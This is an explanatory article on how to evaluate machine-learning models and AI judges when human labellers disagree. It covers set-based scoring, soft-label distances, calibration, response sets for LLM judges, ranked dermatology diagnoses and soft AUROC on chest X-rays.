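Counting an answer as correct whenever it is in the labeller's set raises models' scores when the sets are large. With four classes, a random guess is right 25% of the time against hard labels, 50% against sets of two and 75% against sets of three. A score of 90% is therefore less impressive when the labellers ticked more classes. One correction is to subtract the score for guessing and divide by the most that a model could gain over guessing. The 90% then becomes 0.8 for sets of two and 0.6 for sets of three. The correction still treats all the classes in a set as equally good answers. If the labeller ticks wolf, dog and coyote but gives coyote a probability of only 10%, a model that answers "coyote" gets full credit.

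The same weakness affects the evaluation of models that predict sets, since a model that always names all four classes is never wrong. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, therefore judge predicted sets by their size as well as by how often they contain the truth. The predicted sets are credal sets, and the truth is the crowd distribution. They hold back some labelled items and measure the distance between the model's prediction and the crowd distribution for each. With 99 such items and a target of containing the truth 90% of the time, the cutoff is the 90th smallest distance. For a new item, the credal set contains every distribution whose distance from the prediction is less than the cutoff.

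If the new items come from the same source as the held-back ones, the set will contain the crowd distribution at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is. A good model might need a cutoff of 0.15 and a bad one 0.40. Both reach the 90% target, so the only way to tell which is better is to compare the size of their sets.

Soft labels have a different weakness when they come from only a few votes, because chance variation in the votes counts as model error. Suppose 90% of all possible labellers would call an animal a wolf, the rest would call it a dog, and a model predicts exactly those shares. Its KL divergence should be zero, but measured against the observed votes it averages 0.11 with five votes per photo and about 0.01 with 50.

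On average, this noise adds the same amount to the divergence of every model tested on the same data, so it doesn't favour either model in a comparison, provided there are enough photos for chance differences to cancel. But a divergence of 0.15 on one dataset may be a better result than 0.10 on another with more votes per item.

### Distances and ordered classes

Learning with Disagreements is a series of competitions for models that predict how people's labels vary. Earlier rounds scored predictions by cross-entropy. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*) replaced this measure for the third round, citing research that found it behaves counterintuitively. For example, cross-entropy penalises even a perfect prediction when labellers disagree.

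The organisers used four datasets and set two tasks. In the first, a model predicts the crowd distribution for each item. In the second, it predicts each labeller's answer, given a code that identifies the labeller and details such as age and gender.

| Dataset | Items | Labels | Labellers per item | Measure for distributions | Measure for individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in online replies | 18,778 | Yes or no | 2 to 21 | Manhattan distance | Error rate |
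| Whether one sentence follows from another | 500 | One or more of three classes | 1 to 6 | Manhattan distance, averaged over the classes | Error rate for several labels |
| Sarcasm in replies | 7,036 | 1 to 6 | 4 to 6 | Wasserstein distance | Normalised absolute distance |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 500 | −5 to 5 | 4 | Wasserstein distance | Normalised absolute distance |

The **Manhattan distance** between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For the forest photo, it is 0.72 for model A and 0.32 for model B. In the second dataset, labellers could tick more than one class, so each class has its own yes/no distribution. The organisers average the Manhattan distances over the classes, according to *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a paper by one of the competing teams.

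The Manhattan distance ignores the order of the grades. In one of the sarcasm examples, four people rated a reply 1, 3, 1 and 2, so the soft label is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for the first three grades. Suppose two models match this label except that one puts the final 0.25 on grade 4 instead of grade 3, and the other puts it on grade 6. Both predictions have a Manhattan distance of 0.5 from the label. The Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far the probability has to move, is 0.25 for the first and 0.75 for the second.

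The measures for individual answers differ in the same way. If a model predicts 1, 3, 1 and 5 for these four people, one of the four answers is wrong, by three steps. The error rate is 25%, and it would be the same for a mistake of any size. The normalised absolute distance divides the three-step error by the five steps of the scale and averages over the four people, which gives 15%.

One pair of questions shows why an average rating would be a poor target. Four people judged whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" means the same as "Have you ever seen an alien?", and answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average is 1.25, which is not close to anyone's answer. A model that puts all its probability on 1 has a Wasserstein distance of 3.25 from the four answers, compared with 0.75 for a model that splits its probability equally between −2 and 4.

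But the new distances can favour overconfident models when there are few votes. Take the photos that 90% of people would call a wolf, with five votes each:

| Predicted probability of wolf | Average KL divergence | Average Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, the true share | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 99% | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The five votes are unanimous 59% of the time, and in those cases the more extreme prediction is much closer to them. The Manhattan distance is lowest when the prediction equals the median vote share, which here is 100%, while the KL divergence is lowest when it equals the mean. The Wasserstein distance has the same problem on ordered scales. This matters for the competition because the irony dataset has about five labels per item and the others have about as many or fewer. If the aim is to learn what people in general would say, cross-entropy is the safer choice for such data,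 despite its oddities.

### Calibration when people disagree

Developers can also check a model's calibration over many items, usually by treating the majority label as the correct answer. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that using the majority label this way makes no sense on tasks where people disagree about which class applies. It demonstrates the problem on ChaosNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with 100 labels each.

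Suppose 60% of people would label each of 100 photos of wolf-dog crosses "wolf" and 40% would label it "dog". One model predicts exactly those shares for every photo. Measured against the majority label, which is always "wolf", the model is right 100% of the time with a confidence of 60%, so its calibration error is 40 percentage points. A model that gives "wolf" a probability of 100% has an error of zero. A developer who trusts this measure will choose the second model, or adjust the first until its predictions no longer reflect the people who say "dog".

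Comparing confidence with individual votes instead of the majority fixes this example, because 60% of the votes are for "wolf". But calibration error is still an average over groups of items. If 90% of people say "wolf" for half the photos and 30% for the other half, a model that predicts 60% for all of them is perfectly calibrated, although it is off by 30 percentage points on every photo.

Baan and colleagues therefore compare the model with people one item at a time. Their measures cover how often people choose each class, the order of the classes by frequency, and the entropy of the answers. A model can match one of these and miss another. For the forest photo, a prediction of (0.35, 0.55, 0.10, 0) has the same entropy as the human answers but puts dog ahead of wolf. Model A has the right order, but its entropy is 0.41 instead of 0.93.

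### One number per item as a cheaper reference

Comparing item by item normally takes many votes per item. In *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2024) propose asking labellers for a scalar, a single number on a scale. They studied pairs of sentences in which the second may follow from the first (entailment), contradict it, or do neither (neutral). Labellers say how likely the second sentence is to be true if the first is, instead of choosing a class.

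To compare a model with these answers, the researchers give each class a value, in this case 1 for entailment, 0.2 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. They multiply each value by the model's probability for that class and add the results. If the model predicts 0.60 for entailment, 0.30 for neutral and 0.10 for contradiction, its score is (1 × 0.60) + (0.2 × 0.30) + (0 × 0.10) = 0.66. If the labeller said 0.70, the error is 0.04.

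The evaluation covered five models, one of them with an untrained classifier, on 1,514 pairs with 100 labels each. The scalars came from a method that uses two or three answers per pair. The first measure below compares the model's probabilities with the 100 labels. The other two use only the scalars. The last is the share of pairs of items that the model puts in the wrong order. All three are in percentage points, and lower is better.

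| Model | Error against 100 labels | Error against scalars | Items in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained classifier | 28.7 | 47.9 | 35.2 |
| BERT, trained to reduce bias | 23.7 | 27.7 | 30.1 |
| RoBERTa, base | 18.3 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| RoBERTa, large | 16.1 | 23.6 | 23.0 |
| RoBERTa, large, more extensively trained | 14.4 | 23.1 | 22.9 |

All three measures rank the models in the same order. The comparison covers only five models, and the last two are almost tied on the scalar measures. Still, two or three answers gave the same order as 100, and the researchers say that giving a scalar takes no more effort than choosing a class.

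The scalar loses the shape of the distribution. A prediction of 0.66 for entailment and 0.34 for contradiction also becomes 0.66, although it describes a much sharper conflict than the first prediction. A model can therefore get good scalar results without being calibrated, although bad results do prove that it is miscalibrated. Jiang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the calibration error from the share of items in the wrong order. The bound is loose, because with three classes and these values, every 9 points of avoidable ordering mistakes guarantee only 1 point of calibration error.

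There is evidence that people are bad at stating exact probabilities, but a distortion that raises or lowers everyone's numbers without changing the order of the items doesn't affect the last column of the table. Jiang and colleagues recommend comparing the numbers themselves where possible, and only their order on tasks where people find exact scores hard to give.

The method works best when the classes lie on a natural scale. Wolf, dog, coyote and fox don't, but a team can still ask a useful question about them, such as how likely the animal is to be wild. For the forest photo, the labeller's answer would be 65%, while model A's probabilities for the wild animals add up to 94% and model B's to 50%. This question wouldn't show whether a model confuses wolves with coyotes, since both are wild, so the team has to choose the question that matters most for its purpose.

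### Choosing an AI judge

Developers increasingly use one language model to rate another's outputs for qualities such as relevance or toxicity. The model that does the rating is called an AI judge. To check a judge, developers usually collect several human ratings of each output, treat the most common one as correct, and count how often the judge agrees with it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that this method can lead developers to choose the wrong judge when more than one rating is reasonable. They recommend asking people to tick every reasonable rating, and they call the ticked ratings a response set. This is a candidate set in which a tick means "acceptable".

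Their argument rests on a model of how people arrive at a forced choice. For a yes/no question, a person may accept only "yes", only "no", or both. The model has three parts:

- θ lists the share of people who would give each of these sets if they answered carefully.
- E, the error matrix, gives the chance that someone reports each set, depending on the set they would have given carefully. It covers lapses such as overlooking an answer.
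- F, the forced-choice matrix, gives the chance that someone picks "yes" or "no", depending on the set they report.

The observed shares of single answers are then O = F × E × θ. The developer sees only O but needs θ.

Suppose two groups of people say whether an online comment is toxic, and nobody makes a mistake. In the second group, people who accept both answers pick one at random.

| | Accept only "yes" | Accept only "no" | Accept both | Forced choice: "yes" | Consider "yes" reasonable |
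|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Group 2 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 40% | 70% |

Both groups' forced choices are 40% "yes" and 60% "no", because half of the 60% in group 2 who accept both answers say "yes". But if a website hides every comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, it should hide this one for group 2 and not for group 1. More ratings would only measure the same 40% more precisely. Mistakes can also shift the share of "yes" answers, which rises to 43% if a tenth of the people in group 2 who accept both answers overlook "no".

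The same effect can make a good judge score badly. Suppose the human raters are like group 2. One AI judge answers "yes" in 40% of repeated runs and never accepts both answers. Another accepts the same sets of answers as the raters, in the same proportions, but always answers "yes" when it accepts both, so it answers "yes" in 70% of runs. Standard validation picks the first judge because it matches the human forced choices perfectly, while the second disagrees with the majority. However, only the second would correctly hide the comment.

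Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 real rating tasks, including rating the fluency and factual consistency of summaries. They scored each judge on how well it decided which outputs to block and how well it estimated the share of outputs with a given property. Judges selected by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

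That figure is the worst case, and part of the experiment was simulated. Guerdan and colleagues asked each language model for both single ratings and response sets, ten times per item, but the existing human data contained only single ratings. They simulated the human response sets using β, the chance that a person who picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. In the example, β is 0 for group 1 and 0.5 for group 2. They varied β over the range they had measured in the language models, which was 0.10 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries. Nobody knows where people fall in that range, and the simulation uses one value for every item in a task.

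The researchers also defined success on both jobs by the share of raters who would accept a rating, which favours measures based on response sets. This target makes sense for a website that wants to know what people could reasonably object to, but a project that wants people's single best answer has less reason to use it.

When only forced choices were available, comparing full distributions worked better than comparing majority labels. The best measure was the KL divergence with the human distribution first, which was almost as good as response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Reversing the order of the distributions could give poor results. For the fluency of summaries, the reversed divergence ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that choice increased the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points. Both models are now old, but the error comes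 from how they choose labels in doubtful cases, and newer models may also do this differently from people.

A project doesn't need response sets for all its data. In the study, 100 items with both kinds of rating gave an estimate of F accurate enough to select judges almost as good as those chosen with complete sets. A project can also offer "maybe" as an answer and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. Each of the three possible sets then has its own answer, so a forced choice loses no information.

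### Rankings that depend on who took part

A ranking of AI systems based on majority labels can also change when different people do the rating. If five people split 3 to 2 in favour of "correct", a random three of them will have a majority for "incorrect" 30% of the time. When two systems have nearly equal scores, a few such reversals can swap their places.

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) replaces the majority label with partial credit. It uses all the ratings to estimate how strict and how reliable each rater is, then calculates the probability that an output is incorrect, partly correct or correct. If these probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the three levels are worth 0, 0.5 and 1 point, the output scores 0.75, whereas a majority label would give it a full point. In tests with simulated raters and four sets of human ratings, rankings based on partial credit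 were more stable than majority rankings, especially when raters differed widely or some answered maliciously.

But the method assumes that every output has one correct level and that any other rating is an error. This conflicts with Guerdan and colleagues' view that two different ratings can both be reasonable. If a careful minority of raters interprets an ambiguous guideline differently, the method may treat them as unreliable and give their ratings less weight. The ranking would then be stable partly because the method had discounted a legitimate view.

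### Ranked diagnoses

Dermatologists who look at a photo of a rash often give a differential diagnosis, a ranked candidate set of conditions that could explain it. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019) used a form of voting to combine the lists of three dermatologists per case, drawn from a pool of 14, who each gave up to three diagnoses. The combined lists were more reproducible than those of individual dermatologists, scoring 0.73 against 0.62.

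SCIN, a public dataset of skin photos that patients took themselves, combines such lists with fixed weights. A dermatologist's first diagnosis counts 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, and the totals are then scaled to add up to one. Suppose three dermatologists give these lists:

| Dermatologist | First | Second | Third | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eczema | Psoriasis | – | 1.50 |
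| 2 | Psoriasis | Eczema | Ringworm | 1.83 |
| 3 | Eczema | – | – | 1.00 |

The result is 58% eczema, 35% psoriasis and 8% ringworm (rounded). These percentages come from rankings, which don't record how much likelier one condition is than another, so they aren't probabilities. The dermatologist with the longest list also contributes 42% of the total weight, while the one who named a single condition contributes only 23%. Scaling each dermatologist's weights to the same total before adding them would give all three equal weight.

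Stutz and colleagues also studied evaluation in dermatology and showed that ignoring uncertainty makes a model's performance look too good, according to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026). In the example, this could happen if a developer took "eczema" as the truth. A model that answered "eczema" would be scored as 100% right, although the panel's lists give that answer only 58% of the weight.

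Lists can also make comparisons between people and models unfair, since a model that names three conditions has three chances to match a dermatologist who names one. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, avoided this when they compared three low- and mid-priced models with dermatologists on 78 SCIN cases. For each case, they set aside one of the three dermatologists and used the other two as the reference. The model could name only as many conditions as the dermatologist set aside. They repeated this for each dermatologist, which gave 234 comparisons. The results below are for models that saw only the photos.

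| What counts as a match | Dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis that either reference dermatologist listed | 74.4% | 68.4% | 56.8% | 55.1% |
| First diagnosis is one that either listed | 58.1% | 55.1% | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Any diagnosis that both listed | 30.8% | 30.8% | 24.8% | 19.2% |
| First diagnosis is the pair's combined first choice | 28.6% | 29.1% | 21.8% | 17.1% |

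The models rank in the same order on every measure, but the gap between the best model and the dermatologists varies. Gemini trails them by six percentage points on the most lenient measure and matches them on the two strictest. Someone who reported only one row could therefore conclude either that the model equals a dermatologist (the last row) or that it falls short (the first).

With 78 cases, each percentage has a typical error of about five points, so even the six-point gap could be chance. The cases were also unusually hard. SCIN does not record which dermatologist gave which diagnosis, so the researchers had to reconstruct the separate lists. They could do this for only 78 of 318 suitable cases, mostly ones where the dermatologists were less decisive. The comparison may also be unfair to Claude, because about a tenth of its diagnoses had no equivalent in the dataset's list of conditions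 and were automatically counted as wrong.

### X-rays and borderline cases

In a yes/no task, such as deciding whether an X-ray shows fluid around the lungs, developers often measure how well a model ranks the images. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC normally needs hard labels, so an image that six out of ten doctors call positive counts the same as one that all ten call positive.

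*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the area under the ROC curve for soft labels. An image with a 60% chance of being positive counts as 0.6 of a positive image and 0.4 of a negative one. The measure adds up pⱼ(1 − pᵢ) for every pair in which the model ranks image j above image i, where pⱼ is the probability that image j is positive. It then divides the sum by the number of positives times the number of negatives, counting fractions.

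If four images are called positive by 100%, 60%, 40% and 0% of doctors, a majority vote labels the first two positive and the other two negative.

| Order in which the model ranks the images | Ordinary AUROC | Soft AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 60%, 0%, 40% | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 100%, 40%, 60%, 0% | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 100%, 60%, 40%, 0% (ideal) | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The first model ranks an image that every doctor calls negative above one they disagree on. Ordinary AUROC doesn't penalise this, because both images are negative by majority. The second model only swaps two borderline images, yet ordinary AUROC scores it well below the first. Soft AUROC scores the second model higher. Even the ideal order has a soft AUROC of 0.84, so soft scores will look low beside ordinary ones.

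Lionetti and colleagues found such reversals in real data. They compared four standard image networks on skin photos and two collections of chest X-rays. The soft measures changed which network ranked first on several tasks, and the winner was often VGG-16, an old network. In a separate test of methods for finding wrong labels in a dataset, one method fell from second place to near the bottom. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the doctors' labels, the soft measures also gave more consistent rankings across 13 tasks. The rankings therefore depend less on which doctors took part, though this doesn't prove that they are correct.

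Elangovan and colleagues describe how disagreement can have a different effect, hiding the difference between an expert and a beginner. They assume that another doctor will agree with the majority about as often as the doctors on the panel do. If 60% of doctors support the majority label on each image, a new doctor's expected accuracy is also 60%, and the chance of getting at least 80 out of 100 images right is about 1 in 60,000. If 90% of doctors support the majority label, the chance is 99%. Someone tossing a coin gets about 50% in both cases, so the expected gap between a doctor and a coin-tosser is only 10 percentage points on the first set of images, compared with 40 on the second.

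They checked this on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had provided the reference labels, and three others had read the same images. The three agreed with the majority 95% of the time when the five were unanimous, but only 63% of the time when the five had split 3 to 2, close to the 60% that the model predicts.

A test set with many split images can make a weak AI model look almost as good as an expert. Suppose a model matches the radiologists' 63% accuracy on the split images but scores only 80% on the unanimous ones, 15 points below the radiologists. If 90% of the test images are split, the radiologists' overall accuracy is 66.2% and the model's is 64.7%.

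The results were similar for images of support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. On unanimous images, the radiologists' F1 score, which reflects both missed findings and false alarms, was 0.98. Two of the AI models, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1, scored more than 0.22 lower. On the split images, the radiologists' score fell to 0.72, while the four models tested averaged 0.76. Earlier studies had reported that AI matched radiologists on this dataset, with overall F1 scores of 0.60 and 0.62.

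Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. This makes weak models easier to spot, but the unanimous images are the easiest, and doctors probably need the most help with the others. When labellers split 3–2 on an image, the majority label is weak evidence of the right answer, but a soft label can still be used to test whether the model is uncertain about the image, as it should be. Developers who have the individual votes can therefore use the unanimous images to check for obvious mistakes, and soft measures to check how the model handles the rest.
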